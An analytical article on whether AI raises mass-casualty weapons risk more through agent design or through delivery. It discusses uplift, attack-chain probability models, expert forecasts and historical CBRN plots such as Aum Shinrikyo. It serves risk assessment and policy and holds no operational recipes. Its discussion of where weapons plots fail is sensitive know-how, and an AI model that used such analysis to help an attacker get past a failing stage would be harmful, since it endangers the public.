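# Design or delivery: where AI adds most to the risk of mass-casualty weapons

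## What do "design", "delivery" and "uplift" mean in this debate?

Mass-casualty weapons can kill or injure very large numbers of people in one attack. Most are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN). The companies that build the most capable AI models aim their weapons safeguards mainly at preventing a model from helping someone make a CBRN agent (the harmful substance or organism itself). Critics reply that AI also helps people steer drones, pick out targets and plan attacks with ordinary explosives, and that these uses deserve as much attention.

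The critics want different things. Ryan Brobst, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that terrorists already kill with guns and bombs, so the most likely violent abuse of AI is a more effective conventional attack. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) complain that safety work focuses too much on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus and neglects chemical weapons, improvised explosives, states and organised groups. Their argument does not cover drones. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concedes part of Brobst's point in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). It counts biological risk among the best-studied kinds of AI misuse and adds that most modern conflict is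 conventional.

Some of this quarrel is about facts. A fair amount of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

### The five stages

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) divides the making and use of a mass-casualty weapon into five stages. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the work, which drew on a survey of weapons experts.

| Stage | What happens | Usual word in public debate |
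|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Somebody works out what to make and how | "Design" |
| Acquisition | They obtain materials, equipment and facilities | Often "design" as well |
| Production | They make the material or components in the needed quantity | Often "design" as well |
| Weaponisation | They turn the product into a usable weapon | Falls between the two words |
| Delivery | They get the weapon to its intended target | "Delivery" |

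An attacker has to get through all five, and each takes different skills. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) starts the chain earlier, with a malicious or reckless intention, whereas Bajema and Zarka treat intention separately, as what decides whether anyone starts.

Design in the strict sense means choosing or inventing a harmful agent or device before anyone makes it. It is part of research and development. Bajema and Zarka point out that even a theoretically perfect design does not provide the ability to manufacture a weapon safely, reliably and at scale.

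In public argument, people tend to lose that distinction and use "design" or "engineering" for the first three stages together. Hersman and Nelson open with an example. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a box of test tubes to a White House office building. They held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and he said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe and ideas for carrying out an attack. The article treats the episode as a sign of how far AI had lowered the barriers to "engineering" a bioweapon. But the recipe belongs to research and development, the ingredients to acquisition, and the advice on an attack to delivery. The story doesn't include production, the step of putting the ingredients together.

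The same thing happens with research results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting a protocol means getting a procedure to work in the lab, which is production. The report also cites a trial on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Law and treaties limit what researchers may try, so many studies use harmless substitutes such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria, which are also production tasks.

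Bengio and colleagues describe a case of design itself, in which researchers used a biological foundation model (a large model trained on biological data) to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. They add that AI designs often fail to work as intended, so somebody still has to test them physically. The virology result is not evidence that AI has made weapons easy to design, though it may be worrying for other reasons.

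### Uplift, raising the ceiling and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources they already have. If someone can fix a dripping tap in an afternoon with a manual and a search engine, but in an hour with a chatbot that can look at photographs, the uplift is the time saved. It would be smaller if they could already get help from a neighbor who is a plumber.

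Actual usage is less consistent than that definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, under its earlier name, tied uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has used the word for changes between successive versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. The paper also objects that "uplift" presupposes improvement, when access to AI may change nothing or make people worse at a task. Bajema and Zarka use the word only for help to novices, so their claims about "uplift" cover fewer cases than the same claims from RAND would.

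"Raising the ceiling" means that AI extends what already skilled or well-resourced people can achieve. For example, a chess grandmaster who prepares with an engine finds moves that no unaided player would have found, but the engine is much less useful to someone who does not yet know how the pieces move. In the weapons debate, help for novices means that more people can do a known thing, while a higher ceiling means that a few people can do something worse than before.

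Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it. It is smaller when people can already get similar help from other sources. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used this idea to ask how much open-weight models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the developer's oversight.

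Those two baselines can give different answers. An open-weight model that does no more than an existing closed one may add little by the first comparison and a lot by the second. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise compares a new model with both existing models and other technologies. A baseline that includes earlier models rises with every release. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5% over the level before it, the total rises by about 63%, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

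Uplift also differs from marginal risk. Uplift is about how much AI helps a person with a task, whereas marginal risk depends on whether anybody wants to attack and can do everything else the attack requires. Peppin and colleagues made this point in 2024, when most studies measured access to information. They argued that getting information is an early stage and that no harm follows until somebody has made a dangerous organism and released it, so they asked for analysis of every stage. Their assessment of the 2024 models is now dated, but it is still true that large uplift at one stage can add very little risk if nearly everyone would fail at another.

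### What a model can do, and what a person can do with it

A capability is something a model can do by itself when tested, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks don't involve users, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that a high score does not imply that users will do better at real tasks. Users have to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the task themselves. Measuring uplift requires a trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without the AI and compares their results. The virology result is about capability, because it ranks a model against experts and does not show how well a novice would do with the model's help.

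Much of what stands between the two is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) separates three kinds, which baking can illustrate. "Somatic" knowledge is physical, like recognising by feel when dough has been kneaded enough. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, such as the fact that a particular oven runs hot and bread needs ten minutes less in it. "Communal" knowledge is spread among people with different specialities, as when a loaf fails for a reason that a miller would recognise but a baker would not.

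Bajema and Zarka hold that AI cannot replace the dexterity and judgement of experienced technicians, while Bengio and colleagues write that general AI systems can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. Both can be right, since they may be describing different kinds. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to lower the barriers posed by weak and communal tacit knowledge but to have little effect on the somatic kind, at least until laboratory robots take over the handwork.

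The gap between capability and uplift is probably smaller for software than for laboratory work. In Anthropic's drone tests, the model writes flight code, reads the results of a simulated flight and tries again, with no human engineer involved. If a model can finish such a task alone, a user needs little skill to benefit from it, at least until the code has to run on real hardware. Most people can't hand laboratory work over to a model in this way. A good score on a coding task may therefore be stronger evidence of uplift than an equally good score on laboratory questions.

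Uplift can take more than one form. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) scores a model's effect on a plan's scientific accuracy separately from its effect on operational tradecraft, and the two scores often differed. The chemical tests found no scientific uplift, but the model's help with revising the operational side of existing plans came close to the threshold for material uplift. A test limited to scientific questions can therefore miss operational help. The scores rate written plans, however, and according to the paper they do not show that anyone could have carried one out.

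### Two meanings of "delivery"

For Bajema and Zarka, delivery is the last of the five stages, getting an existing CBRN weapon to its target. People who follow drone warfare usually use the word to mean striking people with conventional munitions. Anthropic's tests concern delivery in this second sense, in particular terminal guidance, the automated steering of a weapon over the last part of its path. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also lists biological misuse and conventional weapons as separate areas of harm.

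The complaint that developers ignore delivery is much stronger for conventional strikes than for CBRN weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's danger threshold, which a model reaches when it would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". This threshold includes deployment, at least on paper, but does not cover a drone with an ordinary explosive charge.

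The definition of "delivery" can reverse the answer. If it means carrying a CBRN agent, then design and delivery are stages of one process, and help with the last stage is useless to someone who never managed to produce the agent. Showing that delivery matters most would require evidence that attackers who already have a working agent tend to fail when they try to deliver it.

If delivery means conventional strikes, the comparison is between two different sorts of attack. A conventional attacker does not need to invent a new agent, because the weapons already exist. Bajema and Zarka note that groups weigh CBRN weapons against conventional ones, which are usually much easier to acquire, use and control. Finding and hitting the target are then a far larger share of the remaining difficulty, so AI that helps with them looks more important.

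People in this debate also measure risk in different ways. A drone that hits one vehicle is not a mass-casualty weapon. Brobst's argument in Breaking Defense is based on probability and the cumulative effect of many deadlier attacks, while the argument for concentrating on CBRN is based on how bad a single rare event could be. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and still give opposite answers, if one ranks risks by expected deaths per year and the other by how many people the worst single event could kill.

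### The kinds of AI involved

General language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text and will attempt almost any task a user can describe. Sandbrink expected them mostly to lower barriers by making existing knowledge available to more people.

Specialised biological and chemical design tools learn from data such as protein sequences or molecular structures, and scientists use them to find drugs and study disease. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 biological design tools in 76 countries, and developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Sandbrink expected these biological tools chiefly to raise the ceiling of harm, though they might also lower barriers if their designs ever worked without laboratory testing. He called most of these risks speculative at the time. His greatest worry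 was that a language model would put a design tool within reach of people who could not otherwise operate it. Bengio and colleagues report that developers are now adding chat interfaces to design software, though how much this helps novices remains unclear.

The software that steers drones is usually narrow AI, which does one job. On the small attack drones that Ukrainian forces fly, according to Anthropic, an operator locks on to the target and onboard vision software flies the last stretch. A language model is used only before the flight, if at all, to write or improve the steering code, so a company's safeguards on its chatbot can affect only that step.

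This boundary is moving too. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs have built a test called Drone-Bench, in which a general-purpose model flies a drone and has to find and follow something.

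## How could anyone tell which stage is the bottleneck?

The bottleneck is the stage where help would most increase the chance or scale of a successful attack. Finding it takes some arithmetic, because the value of help at one stage depends on how well attackers do at the others.

### A chain with invented numbers

Suppose an attacker has to pass three stages, A, B and C. In this made-up example, the chance of passing A is 0.1, the chance of then passing B is 0.5, and the chance of then passing C is 0.8. The chance of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, or one attempt in 25.

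If an AI system doubles the attacker's chance of passing A, the product rises to 0.08. If it instead makes passing C certain, the product rises only to 0.05, because the attacker already had an 80% chance of passing C. Making success at any stage certain divides the product by that stage's current chance, which multiplies it by 10 for A, 2 for B and 1.25 for C.

A stage's position in the chain doesn't determine whether it is the bottleneck. If the last stage, C, were the one with a chance of 0.1, it would be the bottleneck. Every stage is necessary, so design doesn't matter most just because everything else depends on it, and delivery doesn't matter most just because nobody gets hurt without it.

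Room for improvement at a stage only sets an upper limit on the risk AI can add there, though. If AI can't help with stage A, that stage still stops most attackers, but the risk AI adds comes from other stages.

Successful attacks also differ in how many people they hurt. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common danger thresholds across AI companies, defines expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. With one attempt, a 0.04 chance of success and 10 casualties per success, the example starts at 0.4 expected casualties. Doubling the chance of passing A raises that to 0.8. If help at C instead triples the casualties per success without changing the chance of passing C, expected harm rises to 0.04 × 30 = 1.2, so help at C adds more expected harm than help at A.

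| What AI does (invented numbers) | Chance of success | Casualties per success | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Doubles the chance at A | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Makes C certain | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Triples casualties through C | 0.04 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Doubles A and triples casualties | 0.08 | 30 | 2.4 |

In the last row, the effects of the two kinds of help multiply. Separately they add 0.4 and 0.8 casualties, but together they add 2.0. That is 0.8 more than the sum of their separate effects, and there is no unique way to divide this excess between A and C.

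A test that measures only whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would score the help in the fourth row as zero. The biological threshold that Anterola and colleagues sketch has this gap. It would trigger when AI multiplies the chance of completing the whole chain by some agreed factor, such as two, and their biological analysis assigns no values to attempts or casualties. A system that made each successful attack three times worse, without making success more likely, would not trigger it.

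### What the product leaves out

Multiplying the chances of passing each stage gives the exact overall chance if each one is the chance for people who have passed the earlier stages. It gives the wrong answer when someone estimates the stages separately and multiplies the averages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two stages with a chance of 0.9, while the other half pass each with a chance of 0.1. The average chance at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.25. The true chance of passing both is 0.41, because nearly everyone who passes the first stage is skilled.

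*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, found that most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at others. Correcting for this takes a lot of work, since five parameters have ten pairs that might be linked and ten parameters have 45. Anterola and colleagues propose the simpler remedy of setting the probabilities separately for each level of attacker skill.

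Differences in skill also affect who the attacker is likely to be. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) modelled an attack as a chain of steps, with many weak actors and few powerful ones. In the model, the expected perpetrator of a biological event was a powerful actor, but weaker actors quickly became the more likely perpetrators when the chain had fewer steps. Where the steps were unequally hard, the hardest one limited success the most. An AI system that removed a step altogether could therefore change the kind of attacker to expect, as well as raise the overall risk.

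Attackers can also try again. Someone with a 0.1 chance of passing A on each attempt has about a 0.52 chance of passing it within seven independent attempts. B, at 0.5, is then the bottleneck, although each attempt at A is as hard as before. Retrying is possible only after failures that don't end the plot. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) draws its pathway as a straight line but cautions that real steps backtrack, repeat and change order.

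An attacker can get through some stages by more than one route. If an attacker can try two routes that each work half the time and fail independently, the chance of passing is 0.75. Anterola and colleagues think that acquisition and delivery of a biological agent may both offer multiple routes, so a model with a single small number for either would understate the risk. They call this a judgement that specialists still dispute. If they are right, delivery is less of an obstacle than a simple chain implies, and AI has less room to help there.

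A chain of fixed probabilities follows one weapon from start to finish, so it doesn't account for an attacker who gives up on that weapon and chooses an easier one. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced a large probabilistic assessment of bioterrorism, which the National Research Council severely criticised in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The council found mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support, and it raised basic questions about how the assessment represented terrorist behaviour.

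AI may change how many people attempt an attack. Suppose that doubling the chance at A also makes the attack look feasible enough to double the number of attempts. Expected harm becomes 2 × 0.08 × 10 = 1.6, which puts A ahead of C again. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* had a similar worry that attacks made for money might increase sharply once they paid well, until defenders responded.

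If the chance of completing one stage is zero, help with every other stage is worthless. Much of the reassurance about AI and weapons depends on this, and it no longer holds once people start to get past that stage. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the physical and hands-on stages of biological weapons work hold people back now, but that automation and design tools are weakening those barriers. They would therefore treat the reassurance as temporary and monitor whether it still holds.

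### Forecasts of the total

One way around these difficulties is to ask well-informed people to estimate the overall risk instead of analyzing each stage. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Each estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI systems achieved particular test results.

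The median expert gave 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. In that scenario, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from circumventing their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

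Most of the experts expected the virology result after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

That accident allows a rough check. If the conditional forecast was right, the risk for 2028 should now be around 1.5%. The institute later questioned a second panel of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that this panel's median forecast for a slightly broader event in the same year was 0.3%. The panels differed in make-up, so the comparison is imperfect, but the first panel seems to have overestimated how much that test result would worry people once it arrived.

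The second panel also predicted the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete all the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

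Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what would happen to the risk if a repeat of the trial found AI users succeeding five times as often as people with only the internet. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in novice skill slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. This could mean that novices account for about a third of the baseline, since multiplying 0.1 percentage points by five and leaving the other 0.2 unchanged gives 0.7. The rest would come from people who already have the skills, or from laboratory accidents, which the question also covered. But the forecasters didn't supply this breakdown, and the same pattern would appear if other stages held novices back.

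The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In the second panel's first round, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A forecast of the total risk also can't show which stage is the bottleneck, because someone who thinks delivery is hard and someone who thinks production is hard can both forecast 0.3%.

### Models built stage by stage

When Peppin and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, they knew of no empirical study connecting better access to information with later steps in an attack. The fullest attempt since then to trace that connection is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the research organisation GovAI. It covers one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic.

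Righetti's model has six parameters: how many people there are of a given type, how many of them could make a virus, how many could carry out the operation without being stopped, how many would try in a given year, whether a release would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. He estimated them for three groups with different levels of education, using past cases, interviews, comparisons with other kinds of events, and survey forecasts. He then ran simulations that drew each parameter's value from a range.

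| Righetti's scenario, before any added safeguards | Chance of an epidemic per year (90% range) | Expected deaths per year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| AI coaches laboratory work and attack planning | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 14,000 (1,000–305,000) |
| AI also helps to find a more dangerous virus | 1.3% (0.17–14.63%) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |

The coaching scenario assumes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people write attack plans that a panel of judges would call satisfactory. The number of people who could make a known virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are in groups Righetti thinks are less likely to try.

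The effects of ability and willingness multiply, as those of the two kinds of help did in the invented example. When Righetti raised only the graduates' success in the laboratory, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their willingness to attack, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both took the figure above 100,000. A trial of laboratory skill measures only ability, and willingness is harder to study.

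Between the second and third rows of the table, the chance of an epidemic increases by about a quarter while expected deaths nearly quadruple. Almost all of the extra harm comes from deadlier outbreaks. Casualties rose in the invented example because of help at the last stage, but here they rise because of help with design, so a higher casualties term doesn't by itself support either side of the debate.

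The model is of little use for judging AI's effect on delivery. Its coaching scenario includes help with operations, but Righetti left the chance of operational success unchanged. He reasoned that the AI's help would roughly offset the lower average ability of the additional people reaching that stage. That assumption is defensible for estimating the total, but it makes the model unsuitable for comparing design with delivery, because AI's effect on delivery never appears in the results.

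Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. In the coaching scenario, their median estimate for the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These results are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had first read a draft of his reasoning, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. Their individual ranges for some parameters did not overlap. Uncertainty grew along the chain, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of a thousand for expected deaths.

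The LessWrong commenter asked whether estimates built up from individual steps are any more accurate than telling experts what a model can do and asking them for the annual risk. Righetti's baseline and the Forecasting Research Institute's are within a factor of two, but this offers limited reassurance because the events differ and Righetti used data from the institute's survey as one of his inputs. Many participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that such thin data justify complex models. The better argument for a stage-by-stage model is that it exposes assumptions, such as the one about operational success, that a single forecast would hide.

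In computer security, modellers have more data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a study in which the risk researcher Malcolm Murray showed security experts increasingly hard tasks that an AI model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with that model would be to complete a particular step. The experts can draw on years of recorded breaches. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the broader method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray and colleagues, 2025) to biological weapons and decided that they could not defend any number. Sophisticated modern biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how often people attempt them, how often they complete every step, or how many people the attacks would kill. Experts can refine their guesses but have no record to check them against.

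### Ranking the stages without knowing the risk

Finding the bottleneck takes less information than estimating the risk. In the invented example, doubling A doubles expected harm, and tripling casualties triples it. Tripling casualties has the larger effect whether the original chance of success was 0.04 or 0.0004, because the starting level cancels out. Jackson and colleagues make a related point about whole models. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still identify the same countermeasure as doing the most good, and for many decisions that shared result matters more than the difference in estimates.

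The comparison needs the factor by which AI changes the chance of passing each stage, along with any change in casualties and in the number of people who try. Leaving out one factor can reverse the ranking, as doubling the number of attempts did above. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found that existing tests concentrate on planning and on parts of modifying an agent. None of the indicators they assessed was specific to delivery.

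## What do past chemical and biological attacks show about where plots fail?

Tests of AI provide little evidence about delivery, but past attacks provide some. A handful of groups outside government have seriously tried, without help from AI, to hurt large numbers of people with chemical or biological weapons, and historians and investigators have worked out roughly how far each one got.

| Case | Resources | Outcome | Where it fell short |
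|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | A commune with its own hospital | 751 ill, no deaths | Nowhere, given its limited aim |
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological, 1990–95 | Scientists and a great deal of money | No known casualties | Production, delivery or both |
| Aum Shinrikyo, sarin, 1994–95 | The same | 22 deaths, over 5,900 injured | Reached delivery, with few deaths for the number exposed |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One government scientist, according to the FBI | 5 deaths, 17 others ill | Reached delivery, with unclear intent |
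| Al-Qaeda, to 2001 | Camps, money, a few scientists | No attack | Acquisition or early production |
| Islamic State, 2014–17 | An army and a territory to tax | Dozens of attacks, few deaths from chemicals | Production quality and delivery |

### The cases

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, some of them scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, according to a 2026 article by the journalist Peter Bergen for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In 1993 its leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered senior members to develop the nerve agent sarin, and they succeeded. The cult released it in a residential part of the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *地下鉄サリン事件* ("The subway sarin attack"), Asahara ordered the Tokyo attack to prevent a police raid he expected. The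 death toll is therefore an unreliable measure of what the cult could do.

Reports of the Tokyo casualties differ. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives 13 killed and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo, and 8 killed and 140 injured in Matsumoto. The Tokyo injury figure counts people who received payments under a law for the cult's victims. The justice ministry also counts a fourteenth victim, who died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness. DW's *15 years since nerve gas attack on Tokyo subway* (2010) reported that police had raised their count of the injured from about 5,500 to over 6,000. In 2018, the US National Defense University's publisher, NDU Press, gave 12 dead and more than 1,000 injured.

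Judged by its more than 5,800 injuries, the Tokyo attack was a mass-casualty attack, and Aum got through every stage. Bergen instead judges by deaths and concludes that the cult never had a true weapon of mass destruction, only one of mass disruption.

In September 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, hoping to keep local people from voting. The Counter Extremism Project's *Bioterrorism* calls it the largest act of bioterrorism in the United States. Investigators at first blamed restaurant staff and took about a year to recognise the outbreak as deliberate. The commune considered a larger attack before the election but instead put its effort into registering homeless people as voters. It had completed every step of an attack, including delivery, using an agent that makes many people ill but rarely kills.

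The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a US government biodefence laboratory, had sent them alone. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial, and in 2011 the National Research Council judged that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the material came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the access and skill that Aum lacked, and he used the postal service for delivery. Yet the letters killed about a tenth as many people as Omar Mateen, who shot 49 dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. But one batch of the letters told the recipients to take penicillin, so mass death may not have been the aim.

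Al-Qaeda wanted to attack with nuclear or biological weapons but never came close. Before September 2001, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who showed him a sketch of how to build a nuclear bomb. Bin Laden said he had the fissile material, which Bergen considers almost certainly false. This is one of the clearest cases on record of a group having a design without producing a weapon. The 9/11 Commission also reported that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian member with scientific training, spent several months trying to grow anthrax at a laboratory near Kandahar. The American invasion ended that work, so nobody knows whether it would have failed, or at what stage.

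The Islamic State and its predecessor had the least trouble getting weapons to a battlefield. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the blasts were killing people, rather than the chlorine. The Islamic State later used chlorine dozens of times. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas, of lower quality than First World War armies had, and loaded it into bombs and rockets. It then had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City.

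Those two efforts fell short at different stages. The group did not have to make chlorine, which is an industrial product, so the chlorine effort fell short in weaponisation or delivery. The group already knew how to fire rockets, and its mustard gas was of poor quality, which suggests that the mustard effort fell short in production.

### Two readings of Aum's biological programme

Most of the argument over bottlenecks centers on Aum's biological work. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, called the cult the only group to that date that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. It worked on anthrax and botulinum toxin, and sent trucks to attack two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, apparently without hurting anyone.

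One reading is that Aum failed because it never made a dangerous agent. Rosenau thought that obtaining and growing one had proved much harder than people suspected. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), from a project headed by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. According to the study, as retold in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a member fell into a vat of supposed botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness.

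This reading also explains why the same cult, with the same leaders and money, failed with biology but succeeded with sarin. Danzig said that an appropriately trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical agent, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", which is a physical kind of tacit knowledge.

The other explanation for Aum's failure is that it could not spread the agents it had. Rosenau called dissemination a major hurdle for any group seeking mass casualties with biological agents. According to Global Security Newswire, Danzig's team found that the cult never developed an effective way to spread its biological agents and missed its targets even when the equipment worked. This explanation also fits the Tokyo attack better, since the cult had a real nerve agent and a crowded, enclosed place, yet the death toll was 14.

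The attacks alone don't show which of these readings is right. Nobody would have fallen ill if the material was harmless or if the cult missed its targets, and either failure would have hidden whether the other step worked. The vat story comes closest to an independent test, and it suggests that the problem was production. But it concerns one batch, and researchers heard it many years later from members of an organisation whose leaders had routinely exaggerated their progress to Asahara.

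Both readings may well be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Aum had a 0.05 chance of making a working agent and a 0.05 chance of then delivering it. The chance of doing both is 0.0025. Making either stage certain would raise that twentyfold, but the cult would still fail 19 times out of 20 because of the other stage. There is little point in arguing over which stage was the bottleneck in a case like this.

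Some of Aum's failure was not specific to any one stage. Bleek, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, attributes the group's struggles as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of biological weapons, and warns that later groups may be less inept. Rosenau doubted that a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent cult could exercise the scientific judgement that such a programme needs. If bad management ruined both production and delivery, a better-run group might not fail in the same way at either stage.

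Danzig's team called the Japanese police "remarkably lax", yet found that occasional police activity led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times. In ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, a lawyer for the survivors says that the police could have prevented the attack had they linked the cult to its earlier crimes. Danzig's team also stressed that terrorists need time for trial and error, which brings risk, according to Fox News' *Study*. At any stage that takes practice, help that let a group manage with fewer trials would therefore save time and give the group fewer chances to get caught.

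### What governments needed

Governments have succeeded at production and weaponisation, but with resources that no cult has had. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975 and broke it from the start with the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation dating from the early 1970s. Ken Alibek, once its deputy director, put its staff at more than 30,000. Foreign governments learned the truth only between 1989 and 1992. Iraq's covert programme was much smaller, but it began in 1974 and built up its large stocks between 1988 and 1991, while Aum's biological effort lasted about five years.

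In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the weapons proliferation scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares several of these programmes and concludes that organisation mattered more than money or materials. Programmes did better when skilled teams stayed together under competent managers and shared what they knew. Written instructions were not enough even within the Soviet system, where a new production site needed experienced people from older ones. Secrecy made passing on knowledge harder because it kept specialists from talking to each other.

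The same problem is worse for a clandestine group, which has fewer people, cannot recruit openly, and may lose the only member who knows how to do something if that person is arrested. This is the best argument for expecting production to stay hard for non-state groups, but it is a weaker argument that production is harder than delivery. Governments already have armed forces that deliver weapons, so Biopreparat's experience doesn't show how hard delivery would be for a cult.

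Aum's sarin is a partial counterexample, because a badly run, secretive organisation did make a nerve agent and kill people with it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusion is about biological weapons, and it would be a mistake to extend it to chemical ones.

### How often plots reach each stage

Case histories favour famous plots, so counts are also useful. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a database that START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiled from public sources. The database lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024 in which people with mostly ideological motives pursued or used CBRN materials. Of these, 284 reached an attack or an attempted attack.

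Binder's percentages imply that about 52% of chemical events reached that stage, compared with about 21% of biological ones. The comparison is rough, partly because 51 plots explored both, but it fits the view that biological agents are harder to obtain or make. Since 2011, the only biological attacks in the data have involved toxins, which are poisons that do not spread from person to person.

The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) draws on an earlier version of the same data, with about 400 chemical incidents up to 2020. About half ended in use. Most perpetrators acquired a chemical and made "a weapon of some sort", which is a low bar. Sarin, which someone has to make, was used in 4 of the 20 incidents involving it, while chlorine was used in 27 of 41. But VX, another nerve agent, was used in 9 of 14. A single group can also account for many incidents, as Aum did with 28, of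 which 16 ended in use.

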